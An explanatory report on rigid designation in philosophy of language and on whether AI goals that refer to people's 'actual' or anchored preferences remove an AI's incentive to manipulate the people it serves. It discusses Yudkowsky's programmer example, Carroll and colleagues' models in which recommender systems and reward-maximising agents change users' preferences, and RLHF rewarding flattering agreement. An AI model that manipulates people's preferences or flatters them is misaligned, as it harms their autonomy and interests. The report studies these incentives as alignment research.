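# Rigid designation and an AI's incentive to manipulate the people it learns from

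## What does it mean for a goal to refer rigidly to people's preferences?

A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to talk about. The philosopher Saul Kripke coined the term to make a point about proper names, but the idea is also useful in AI alignment. An AI whose goal is to give people what they want can, on some ways of framing that goal, succeed by changing what they want. One proposed solution is to make the goal refer rigidly to the preferences people actually have, so that changing their preferences doesn't change the goal.

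Common statements of the aim of alignment leave open whether they refer rigidly to people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the preference-based approach, summarises it for a single user as the view that the AI should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. But suppose Ann wants a vegetable garden today and would want a gravel yard next year if someone persuaded her. "Ann's preferences" then refers to different preferences depending on the date and on whether anyone persuaded her.

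### Names and descriptions

Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), compared the name "Nixon" with the description "the President of the U.S. in 1970". Both pick out the same man. But when we talk about what would have happened if Hubert Humphrey had won the election, the description picks out Humphrey, while the name still picks out Nixon. The name is therefore a rigid designator and the description a non-rigid one. Kripke put the test in terms of "possible worlds", by which he meant only ways things might have gone. He held that we stipulate that we are talking about Nixon in such a world, and he warned against picturing it as a distant country that we inspect through a telescope to find out which inhabitant is Nixon.

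When we describe an imagined situation, what a word refers to depends on how we use it, even if people in that situation would use it differently. For example, Nixon would still have been Nixon if his parents had given him another name.

Kripke also distinguished between using a description to give the meaning of an expression and using it only to fix what the expression refers to. His example was the standard metre. Suppose someone defines one metre as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. Kripke argued that the stick could still have had a different length at that moment, because if someone had heated it, it would have been longer than a metre. The speaker used the stick to pick out a particular length, and "one metre" refers to that length even when we talk about situations in which the stick is longer or shorter. In those situations, "the length of the stick" refers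 to a different length.

A goal refers rigidly to people's preferences if it uses them once to pick out a target, which then stays fixed even if the preferences change. If the goal is instead to match whatever people prefer, an AI could achieve it by changing their preferences. Similarly, a carpenter told to make a rod exactly as long as a certain stick could comply by sawing a piece off the stick, but this wouldn't help if the order were for a rod one metre long.

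A speaker can fix a term's referent without knowing what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rigid Designators* gives the example of a speaker who introduces "Joy" as a name for whichever individual is most filled with joy. The speaker may not know who that is, but the name still refers to that individual, even in imagined situations where he or she is glum. Similarly, a goal could refer rigidly to what Ann wants before anyone knew what that was, and the AI would still have to learn it.

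### "Actually" and "dthat"

"What Ann wants" is a description, and ordinary descriptions are mostly non-rigid. Philosophers have two standard devices for making them rigid.

One way to make a description rigid is to add the word "actual" or "actually". In any world we consider, "the actual P" picks out the thing that is P in the actual world. *On 'actually' and 'dthat'* (Martí and Martínez-Fernández, 2019) uses the example "the actual President of the US". Written while Donald Trump held the office, the phrase picks out Trump even in a description of a world where Hillary Clinton won in 2016.

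The other device is an invented word, "dthat", pronounced almost exactly like "that". David Kaplan proposed it in the 1970s, and in *Demonstratives* (1989) he explained it by the idea that a description can work as a kind of pointing. "Dthat [the tutor of Alexander the Great]" does what a speaker would do by pointing at Aristotle and saying "that man". The description finds Aristotle and then drops out, leaving only the man himself as the thing the sentence is about. With "actual" the description stays in the content and does the selecting afresh in each world. Martí and Martínez-Fernández looked for cases in which this changes whether a sentence is true. The clearest ones they discuss concern worlds where the thing does not exist, and even those depend on disputed choices about how to treat expressions that pick out nothing. For most purposes, then, an AI's goal would rank outcomes the same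 way under either device. (What "actual" amounts to for an agent whose own choices help to settle which world is the actual one is a harder matter.)

Kaplan's account also explains why such devices work. He distinguished the context in which someone uses a sentence from the circumstances in which we evaluate it. For example, nobody can truly say "I do not exist", but the sentence describes a possible circumstance in which the speaker was never born. The context determines whom "I" refers to, and we then check whether that person exists in the circumstance we are evaluating, which need not contain a speaker.

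A goal's anchor is the time or condition that determines what the goal refers to, such as the day before the AI starts work. The anchor corresponds to the context, and the outcomes that the AI compares correspond to the circumstances.

### World, time and person

Kripke defined rigidity across possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the idea also applies to times, and that a term can be rigid under one interpretation and non-rigid under another. "The President of the U.S. in 1970" fixes the date but can refer to different people in different possible worlds. "The actual President" fixes the world, but it refers to Barack Obama when we are discussing 2012 and Trump when we are discussing 2018. A sentence in *Demonstratives* describes a possible future in Pakistan, five years on, where people envy "only those who are actually here now". "Actually", "here" and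 "now" refer to the speaker's own world, place and moment, although the rest of the sentence is about somewhere else.

Goals that mention people's preferences add a third variable, namely whose preferences count. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, dealt with all three variables in a related problem in ethics. Some theories hold that an action is wrong if people would disapprove of it. On one version, the people who matter are the members of the agent's own society, at the time of the action and in the world where it happens. If a change in the atmosphere led those people to approve of torture for fun, it would be permissible among them. On another version, the attitudes of the speaker's society count, as they are when and where the speaker makes the judgement. Torture for fun then stays wrong, however people elsewhere come to feel about it. Vallentyne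 calls an account rigid when the same attitudes count whatever the time, world and agent of the action.

He concluded that, on a rigid account, people's disapproval only picks out some feature of actions, such as failing to maximise happiness. Wrongness is then that feature, and it does not change when people's attitudes do. By the same reasoning, an AI whose goal refers rigidly to Ann's preference for vegetables has a goal about vegetables. Her preference explains how the AI came to have that goal but is not part of it.

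Let *p*(*w*, *t*, *i*) be what person *i* wants at time *t* in world *w*. A goal can fix each of these variables or let it vary with the outcome being considered. "What Ann wants on 1 March" fixes the person and the time but not the world. If someone could have manipulated Ann in February, the phrase refers to one preference in the outcomes where they did and another in the outcomes where they did not. "What Ann actually wants" fixes the person and the world, and may leave the time open. "Whatever the people alive at the time want" fixes none of the three.

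### Goals, policies and pointers

According to *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a goal is a summary description of what an entity is trying to achieve. It can be expressed as a function that ranks possibilities by giving each one a number. Not all preferences fit this form. For example, someone who puts safety absolutely first and considers cost only to break ties can have preferences that no such function captures. The numerical form is still convenient, and the formal work on this subject relies on it. Here, a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each course of events, and it represents a set of preferences.

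A policy specifies what an agent does after each possible history, which is everything the agent has done and observed so far. In the simplest model, an AI uses its goal to score the courses of events that each policy could produce, and it follows the policy with the highest expected score. Whether a phrase in the goal is rigid can change these scores, and therefore which policy the AI follows.

The goal can either list Ann's preferences or contain a goal pointer, a part that refers to something in the world, such as those preferences, without spelling out its content. A non-rigid goal pointer behaves like a spreadsheet cell whose formula refers to another cell, so it changes whenever the other cell does. A rigid one behaves like a cell with a pasted value, except that the AI may not yet know what the value is.

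Designers could write such a pointer by hand into a system that they program directly, but they have less control over a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs score well, and nobody writes the goal down. The model may acquire something that works as a goal pointer, but it may not be the one its designers intended. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that researchers typically describe such failures as a mismatch between the utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that a model has learned and the one humans intended. A rigid and a non-rigid pointer to Ann's preferences could give the same scores for as long as Ann stayed the same, so a mismatch between them would be easy to miss.

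### Two readings of "do what Ann wants"

A report of what someone believes or wants can be read as being about a particular thing, which philosophers call the *de re* reading, or about whatever fits the words, which they call the *de dicto* reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives the example "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This can mean that Ralph believes a particular person is a spy (*de re*) or merely that he believes spies exist (*de dicto*).

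Desires can be ambiguous in the same way. The forum post *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, which discusses how an AI might copy human values, describes a man called Jamal who wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. He may be in love with a particular woman who, in his view, happens to fit that description. Or he may be seeking status and content only with the prettiest girl, whoever she is.

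"Do what Ann wants" has the same two readings. On the *de re* reading, the goal is to bring about what Ann in fact wants, which is the vegetable garden. On the *de dicto* reading, the goal is to make sure that Ann's wants are met, whatever they are. Suppose an outcome scores 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it does not.

| Outcome | *De re* score | *De dicto* score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has vegetables and still wants vegetables | 1 | 1 |
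| Ann has gravel and still wants vegetables | 0 | 0 |
| Ann has vegetables but has come to want gravel | 1 | 0 |
| Ann has gravel and has come to want gravel | 0 | 1 |

The two readings agree as long as Ann does not change her mind and disagree whenever she does. Let *R*ₚ be the reward function that represents preferences *p*. Both readings give a course of events *w* the score *R*ₚ(*w*). On the *de dicto* reading, *p* is Ann's preferences in *w*, so events can affect their score both directly and by changing her preferences. On the *de re* reading, *p* comes from the anchor, so events affect their score only directly.

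Time complicates the distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* goals. *Desires, Scope and Tense* (Graff, 2003) sets out three readings of "Harry wants to meet the mayor of Kenai". Harry may want to meet the particular person who is mayor, the current mayor, whoever that is, or whoever is mayor on the day of the meeting. For Ann, the corresponding goals are the vegetable garden itself, whatever she wants today, and whatever she wants when the work is finished. "Whatever she wants today" is strictly a *de dicto* goal, since it doesn't specify what she wants. But nothing anyone does to Ann tomorrow can alter what it refers to, so for changes made after today, it scores outcomes just as the *de re* goal does.

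Philosophers dispute whether someone who knows a thing only under a description can have a *de re* attitude to it. If Sally reasons on general grounds that whoever is at Disneyland must be happy, she does not seem to believe anything about Bill in particular, even if he is the only person there. The dispute matters less for an AI's goal, which only has to settle which outcomes score well. A pointer of the form "dthat [what Ann wants today]" gives outcomes their *de re* scores whether or not the AI has learned about the vegetables.

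The person a goal refers to can also change. The forum post adds a *de se* reading, for attitudes that involve "I" or "we". People care about the suffering of "our own kind", and an AI that copied this attitude with "our" unchanged would care about the suffering of AIs. A commenter on *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, a companion post, doubted that the problem arises for inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from how they act. The commenter argued that an AI that watches a person reach for a cookie would learn that this person should get the cookie, without coming to want one itself. The post's author replied that real wants come with reasons and conditions that such an example leaves out. The commenter seems right about cookies, because the observation shows whose want it is, but it is less clear what would show this for a value as abstract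 as concern for one's own kind.

Suppose a designer has managed all of this, and the AI's goal refers to what Ann in fact wants, with the world, the time and the person all fixed. If Ann learned to love gravel, a gravel yard would still not count as a success. Does the *de re* reading then remove the AI's reason to change Ann?

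## Why would an AI that serves whatever people want try to change what they want?

Whether the *de re* reading removes the AI's reason to change Ann depends on where that reason comes from. On the *de dicto* reading, the AI can score well either by supplying what Ann wants or by getting her to want something easier to supply. It will do the second whenever its expected score is higher.

### Yudkowsky's programmer

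Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gave a small numerical example. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagined a programmer who tries to give an AI the goal "Do what I want" and comes close to succeeding. The AI scores outcomes like this:

| What the programmer desires | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
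| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

Each row looks sensible by itself, but together they give the AI a reason to change what the programmer wants. The AI gets credit only for things the programmer desires, and more credit when the desire is strong. Suppose the programmer weakly wants X, and X is hard to obtain. The AI can produce X for a score of 20, or it can alter the programmer to want Y strongly and then produce Y for a score of 60. Y could be as useless as iron atoms. Even if the AI were certain of getting X, altering the programmer would have the higher expected score as long as that plan had more than a one in three chance of working.

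Yudkowsky considered three patches and rejected them all. One is to limit the score, or to ignore how strongly the programmer wants things. Suppose a satisfied desire scores 1, whatever its strength, and an unsatisfied one scores 0. If the AI has a 90% chance of obtaining X, and a 99% chance of altering the programmer and then obtaining Y, its expected score is still higher if it alters the programmer. The AI no longer gains by making the programmer want things more strongly or in larger quantities, but it still gains by instilling desires that are almost certain to be met.

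Another fix is to forbid the AI to modify the programmer. Yudkowsky objected that talking to people modifies them, so the AI couldn't talk to the programmer either. If an AI asks Ann whether she would like raised beds, she may begin to want them. To write a ban that still allowed conversation, designers would need a theory of which changes are acceptable.

The last patch is to ban particular methods, such as drugs or surgery. The AI would still gain by changing the programmer, so it would look for a method that wasn't banned. Yudkowsky had a superintelligent system in mind. Such a ban might well restrain a system that could find only a few methods, though less and less as its abilities grew.

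He concluded that flawed designs of this kind generally can't be patched. Three failures don't establish a general rule, but all three patches failed for the same reason. They keep a scoring rule under which the programmer's desires are one more thing the AI can adjust.

Yudkowsky also argued that people don't judge the future in this way. If we did, we would be glad to have someone modify us to want something easy to provide. A commenter on the post doubted this, since people study ascetic philosophies to be content with less, and asked who would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people keep their deeper values and change only what they want as a means to something else. That seems right about the pill, since someone who takes it presumably cares about health and pleasure before and after. It is less clearly right about the ascetic,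 and the second commenter conceded that the idea would be hard to test.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky explained what was wrong with the goal by comparing two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?", so it is right only if it displays 5. The second computes what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so if it displays 7, that makes 7 the correct answer, and the same is true of any other number.

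An AI that aims to match whatever people want resembles the second calculator, since it can make its answer correct by changing what people want. Yudkowsky thought people resemble the first. When we ask what we should do, we are asking something like how to keep our friends from harm and how everyone can have more fun, not what we will end up deciding.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the first calculator is building an AI to answer its question but cannot print the question, which is extremely complicated and exists only in the calculator's circuits. The AI would have to find the question by examining the calculator. One shortcut would be to give the AI a score of 1 whenever it answers whatever question is in those circuits. This has the same fault as the second calculator, because the AI could rewire the first calculator so that its question becomes 1 + 1. People similarly cannot write down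 everything they care about, so their AI's goal has to include a goal pointer, and the shortcut is a non-rigid one. Yudkowsky left open what should replace it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose attempt to summarise Yudkowsky's view had prompted the post, asked in the comments about what this report calls the anchor. He wanted to know where a person's fixed question comes from and whether it has to be tied to a particular time. If someone's preferences change, did they mean something different by "I should" before the change, or were they mistaken at one of the two times?

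### A model in which preferences change

Yudkowsky's table scores finished outcomes, but someone who uses an AI for months changes during that time, and the AI's earlier actions affect how they judge its later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this process.

The Dynamic Reward MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step of an MDP, the world is in some state and the AI takes an action, which affects the probabilities of the next state. A single, fixed reward function scores each step. The Dynamic Reward MDP adds a person whose preferences can change, and each possible set of preferences has its own reward function. (The model's parameter covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and emotions, but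 "preferences" will do here.) A transition rule *T*(*s*′, *p*′ | *s*, *p*, *a*) gives the probability that the next state is *s*′ and the next preferences are *p*′, given the current state *s*, the current preferences *p* and the AI's action *a*. Because the next preferences can depend on *a*, the AI's actions can change what the person wants.

In this model, one event can have several scores. Bob as he is now may hate something that Bob as he might become would love. Designers therefore have to choose whose evaluation counts. Let *e*ₜ be what happens at step *t*, *p*ₜ the person's preferences at that step, and *r*(*p*, *e*) the reward that preferences *p* assign to event *e*. Over *n* steps, two natural choices are:

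- Real-time reward: *r*(*p*₀, *e*₀) + *r*(*p*₁, *e*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ₋₁)
- Final reward: *r*(*p*ₙ, *e*₀) + *r*(*p*ₙ, *e*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ, *e*ₙ₋₁)

Real-time reward scores each event by what the person wants when it happens, while final reward scores the whole course of events by what the person wants at the end. (Scoring everything by the initial preferences, *p*₀, is the counterpart of a fixed target.) Real-time reward has some appeal because the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it, and final reward does because people often understand their experiences better in hindsight.

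Carroll and colleagues argued that existing systems already make these choices implicitly. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to favour the responses people prefer when they compare several. It is closer to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. These matches are approximate and depend on simplifying assumptions, including the assumption that the system can infer a person's preferences from the state.

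Carroll and colleagues argued that designers can't settle whose evaluation counts just by treating Ann's mind as part of the state of the world in an ordinary MDP. If the single reward function scores each event by her preferences at the time, it is the same as real-time reward. Otherwise, the question stays open. They also proved that once designers choose an objective, an ordinary MDP with the full history in its state can represent the same problem, but the designers still have to make that choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the model, likewise concludes that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

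### What counts as an incentive to influence

People's preferences change anyway, so influence has to be a difference from something. Carroll and colleagues compared each policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it gives their preferences a different course from the one they would have taken under inaction, or a different probability of taking some course. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy does this. In symbols, with π₀ for the inaction policy, the condition is

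P(*p*₀, …, *p*ₙ₋₁ | π) ≠ P(*p*₀, …, *p*ₙ₋₁ | π₀) for every optimal policy π.

The word "every" makes the definition strict, since a single equally good policy that left the person alone would mean there was no incentive. The definition is also broad, because it includes side effects. Suppose an AI's objective rewards it only for acting at random, and random actions happen to unsettle people's tastes. The AI gains nothing from the unsettled tastes, yet by this definition the objective creates an influence incentive. Earlier work on agents' incentives generally used narrower definitions, which apply only where changing the preferences helps the agent score higher. Yudkowsky's two ways of scoring 60 instead of 20, making the person's desire stronger and making them want something easier to provide, meet the narrower definitions too.

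The definition requires that some option count as doing nothing, which is awkward for a recommender system that has to show users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treated showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks items by users' votes would show it by default. They acknowledged that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

They also tested a precise version of the ban on modifying people. The AI had to let people's preferences develop exactly as they would if it did nothing, and to maximise real-time reward within that limit. In most of their examples, the best policy within that limit was to do nothing, which supports Yudkowsky's second objection.

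### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of these examples, an AI can at each step either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it exposes him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to expose him to conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. When he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI always to expose him to them, even if he stops being one. No policy is therefore best by both sets of preferences.

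The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still has his natural preferences when it happens. He then likes what he sees, so each later exposure scores 100. If the AI exposes him at every step, the total real-time reward is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three, and 100(*n* − 2) after *n*. Carroll and colleagues found that for every horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to expose Bob every time.

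The problem is worse with final reward. The AI needs only one step, because Bob judges the first exposure after it has changed him, and the objection he would have made beforehand isn't counted in the score.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result, because if the numbers are right, the AI's influence harms Bob by 100 once and then benefits him by 100 repeatedly, so perhaps he is better off. Carroll and colleagues answered that this requires adding up rewards across time and comparing those of Bob's different selves on one scale, and that philosophers and economists dispute both steps. Saying that Bob's natural self should have objected more strongly, in proportion to the number of steps, would not help either. His other self could raise its scores in reply, and the two could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever.

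Another of their examples is harder to defend. The AI can again either influence someone or do nothing, and if it does nothing, the person returns to their original preferences.

| Preferences | Score for doing nothing | Score for influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Changed | 25 | 20 |

With either set of preferences, the person would rather the AI did nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns a reward of 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. Over longer periods, the policy with the highest real-time reward is to influence the person at every step but the last, even though the person never wants it to. The AI earns more because the person rates everything higher after being influenced.

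An influence incentive is not always bad. Carroll and colleagues described Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudges then, but favours them once she has energy. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer. The model can therefore show that an AI has an incentive to change someone, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

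### Longer horizons

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but the same pattern is much more general. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about settings with finitely many states, where each action has a certain outcome. The person has original preferences *A* and can acquire preferences *B* only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it is able to reach. There is no way back from *B* to *A*. (Bob does go back if the AI does nothing, so the theorem does not strictly cover him.)

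Let *v*(*A*) be the highest long-run average real-time reward per step that the AI can get if it never changes the person, and let *v*(*B*) be the highest it can get once it has changed them. The theorem is that if *v*(*B*) > *v*(*A*), there is some *N* such that for every horizon *n* > *N*, all policies that maximize real-time reward over *n* steps change the person from *A* to *B*. In other words, if changed people would be even slightly easier to satisfy on average, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change them.

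The reason is that changing someone has a one-off cost, while the benefit continues. If *c* covers the reward lost in bringing about the change and any unevenness from step to step, the AI's lead after *n* steps is at least

(*v*(*B*) − *v*(*A*)) · *n* − *c*.

The first term grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds *c*, which is finite. For example, if the AI loses 1,000 units of reward by making the change and then gains 1 per step, its gains match the loss after 1,000 steps. A stronger initial objection from the person delays that point but, as long as it is finite, doesn't prevent it. This result assumes that a unit of reward counts equally whenever it arrives. An AI that discounted later rewards steeply enough might never make up the loss.

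### Shorter horizons

One obvious response is to make AI systems short-sighted, which prevents some influence. A system can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training covers only five steps. In Bob's case, a one-step horizon removes the incentive under real-time reward.

Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows why this does not always work. A recommender system can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward immediately, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. With a horizon of one step, the system ignores those later rewards and always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it. With a longer horizon, it takes them into account, and the best policy is to show news until the last step, when no later reward remains to lose.

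YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to discourage clickbait, but a longer horizon could also let a system learn slower strategies, such as making users addicted. Carroll and colleagues described this case as hypothetical and noted that it was still unclear whether real recommender systems learn such harmful strategies.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but the prediction depended on what the system would recommend next. Carroll and colleagues showed that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on data from its latest version, its policy can approach that of a fully far-sighted system. The proof requires accurate predictions and a stable environment, and real services may have neither.

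A similar problem arises when language models are trained on short-term judgements. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, notes that RLHF typically relies on people's preferences between responses within a single session. It argues this favours responses that feel supportive at the time, often because they agree with the user, even when they work against the user's longer-term interests.

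Changing the horizon affects which kinds of influence raise the AI's score, but people's altered preferences still partly determine that score. In 2008, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested changing the scoring instead, so that the AI compares outcomes while holding the programmer's desires fixed.

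## Does pointing at people's "actual" preferences remove the incentive?

The commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* suggested holding the programmer's desires fixed, but that leaves open which desires to fix. The obvious answer is the programmer's actual desires. The word "actual" seems to pick out the right ones, since "the actual President" still referred to Trump when people described a world where Clinton had won.

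But that election was over before anyone used the phrase, whereas an AI's choice of plan helps determine what the actual world will be like. If the AI manipulates the programmer into wanting Y, then Y is what the programmer actually wants.

### Two ways to consider a possible world

Two-dimensional semantics is a family of theories in which a possible world can play either of two roles. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, illustrates them with the word "water". The clear liquid in our oceans is H₂O, but in another possible world the oceans contain a different chemical, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. If we consider that world as counterfactual, a way things might have been, its oceans contain no water, because our word refers to H₂O. If we instead consider it as actual, by supposing that our own oceans turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ.

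The philosophers Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone applied this distinction to the word "actually". They evaluated sentences at a pair of worlds (*v*, *w*), where *v* is treated as the actual world and *w* is the world under discussion. "Actually P" is true at (*v*, *w*) when P is true at *v*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives the example "Obama actually won the 2008 election". This sentence is true if Obama won in *v* and false if McCain won in *v*, regardless of who won in *w*. "Actually" therefore makes a phrase rigid once we have settled which world is actual, but it doesn't determine which world that is.

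Theorists disagree about what *v* represents. For Kaplan, it is the context in which someone speaks. Robert Stalnaker also allowed worlds where people use the same words with other meanings, to explain what listeners learn when they are unsure what a speaker's words mean. For Chalmers, it is a way the world could turn out to be, for all a speaker can tell without investigating. These differences matter for theories of meaning, but analyzing the AI's case requires only the structure that the theories share.

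Suppose the programmer will want X if the AI leaves them alone and Y if it manipulates them. The phrase "what the programmer actually wants afterwards" then refers to the following:

| What the AI really does | Referent when we discuss the world where it leaves the programmer alone | Referent when we discuss the world where it manipulates the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmer alone | X | X |
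| Manipulates the programmer | Y | Y |

The phrase is rigid because its referent stays the same along each row. Without the word "actually", both rows would be "X, Y". The phrase has the same referent with or without "actually" in the top left and bottom right cells, where the world we take as actual is also the one we are discussing. An AI that scores each plan by supposing that it will really carry the plan out uses only those two cells, so adding "actually" to its goal doesn't change the scores.

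### The X and Y example again

With Yudkowsky's numbers, much depends on how the AI compares its plans. The comparison below is this report's own, but it keeps his scores and subtracts 1 from any plan that includes manipulation. The programmer weakly wants X at first, and manipulation always gives them a strong desire for Y. The AI chooses a whole plan at once: whether to manipulate, and whether to make 20 units of X or 30 of Y.

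If the AI's goal is to supply whatever the programmer wants afterwards, its best plan is to manipulate the programmer and make Y, which scores 60 − 1 = 59. Making X without manipulation scores only 20. The other two plans supply something the programmer doesn't want, so they score 0 without manipulation and −1 with it.

Now suppose the AI's goal is to supply what the programmer *actually* wants afterwards, and it scores each plan by supposing that it will carry that plan out. If it supposes that it will manipulate the programmer, then the programmer actually wants Y, so making Y again scores 59. If it supposes that it will honestly make X, the score is again 20.

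The AI could compare its plans differently. It could predict what it will really do, use that prediction to settle what the programmer "actually" wants, and then score every plan by those preferences, including the plans it does not expect to carry out. The scores would be:

| Predicted plan | Leave alone, make X | Leave alone, make Y | Manipulate, make X | Manipulate, make Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
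| Leave alone, make X | 20 | 0 | 19 | −1 |
| Leave alone, make Y | 20 | 0 | 19 | −1 |
| Manipulate, make X | 0 | 60 | −1 | 59 |
| Manipulate, make Y | 0 | 60 | −1 | 59 |

Suppose the AI predicts that it will manipulate the programmer and make Y. That prediction implies that the programmer actually wants Y, so making Y scores 59 with manipulation and 60 without it, and the AI should drop the manipulation. But without manipulation the programmer will go on wanting X, so the prediction was wrong and the best plan is to make X honestly. Once the AI predicts that it will do this, no other plan scores higher, so this plan is stable. Each of the two remaining predictions would also lead the AI to choose a different plan from the one predicted, so honestly making X is the only stable plan.

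If manipulation has no penalty, the bottom row shows 60 for making Y with or without it. Manipulating and making Y then becomes weakly stable, because an AI that expects to do it gains nothing by switching.

Finally, suppose the goal is to supply what the programmer wanted on the day before the AI started work. The referent is X whatever the AI does or predicts, so every row becomes the same as the first. Making X without manipulation scores 20, and manipulating the programmer only subtracts 1.

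The word "actually" appeared both in the version where manipulation won by 59 to 20 and in the version where manipulation was unstable. The results differed because the AI supposed its options differently. With the day-before goal, the date fixes the target, so "actually" is unnecessary.

### Plans that are best if chosen

Decision theorists call a stable option ratifiable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, glosses a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". Let *U*(*B* | *A*) be the expected score of plan *B* given that the AI will carry out plan *A*. Then *A* is ratifiable if

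*U*(*A* | *A*) ≥ *U*(*B* | *A*) for every available plan *B*.

In the table of scores, this means that the predicted plan has the highest score in its own row. An AI that supposes each plan true in turn looks instead for the plan with the highest *U*(*A* | *A*), which is the largest number on the diagonal, 59.

Building an AI that chooses only ratifiable plans does not always prevent manipulation. It worked in the example because the AI could make Y without manipulating anyone, but that isn't always possible. For instance, a video feed may be unable to show people a kind of video without giving them a taste for it. If the AI's only options are to make X honestly or to manipulate people and make Y, both are ratifiable. An AI that predicts it will manipulate people compares 59 for doing so with 0 for making X, so it goes ahead with the manipulation.

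Skyrms describes a puzzle with this structure. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts a person will choose and arranges a reward for that act. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Whichever act the person expects to choose is the better one, so both are ratifiable.

In other cases, no plan is ratifiable. Suppose Ann always wants the garden she didn't get. If the AI predicts that it will plant vegetables, it should lay gravel, and vice versa. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) discusses a similar problem, in which an extremely accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to leave. Halpern proved that a ratifiable act always exists if the agent can randomise, provided that randomising carries no penalty and gives no evidence beyond what the acts it mixes would give. In the box problem, the ratifiable act is to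 choose each box with probability one half, but an AI that chose between vegetables and gravel by tossing a coin would do little to serve Ann's wishes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must choose a ratifiable act. William Harper regarded cases without one as pathological. Halpern did not, and he thought an agent should sometimes take the best act available and put up with the regret. Isaac Levi argued that agents cannot predict their own choices while they are still deciding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may reasonably assign probabilities to its own acts. If Levi is right, the AI could not carry out the comparison that made honesty stable.

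### "Actual" preferences in ethics

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked which life is better for someone whose preferences depend on the life they lead. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagined a philosopher who can either take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life they choose. If the philosopher's actual preferences determine which life is better, then whichever life they choose will be the better one. Bykvist objected that the philosopher would then have to know what they were going to do before they could work out what they should do, leaving nothing to deliberate about.

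Bykvist considered making "actual" rigid, so that only the preferences people have in our own concrete world count. This stops the standard from varying between the worlds we compare. But it doesn't help someone who has not yet chosen, because the choice determines which later preferences our concrete world contains. Bykvist rejected the proposal for other reasons, including that it cannot assess the lives of people who might have existed but never did. He concluded that what counts is how you feel about your life when you are leading it. That may be right about well-being, but as a goal for an AI it would again pick out the diagonal, and the AI could score well by changing how people feel.

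Some philosophers accept the dependence that troubled Bykvist. *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008) gives five counterexamples to the principle that an action's moral status doesn't depend on whether anyone performs it. *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* (Fusco 2015) uses two-dimensional semantics to analyse cases where what an agent ought to do depends on what she does. Even if they are right, this dependence does not protect the programmer, because an AI that picks the largest number on the diagonal still gets a definite answer, which is to manipulate.

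In everyday use, "actual preferences" often means the preferences people already have. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, uses the phrase this way when she contrasts given preferences with "not-yet-actual" ones. She imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them strongly desire whatever is already the case. One possible rule is to satisfy people's actual preferences first and to change preferences only when satisfying them is impossible. This rule forbids the machine only if "actual" refers to the time before the machine runs, because afterwards the new preferences are the actual ones.

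Zinke doubted that the value of satisfying preferences could justify such a rule on its own, since the machine satisfies more of them. She thought the justification would have to come from something like personal autonomy. If so, designers who tie a goal to people's past preferences are adding a value of their own to "give people what they want", rather than just stating it more carefully.

### Ord's question about time

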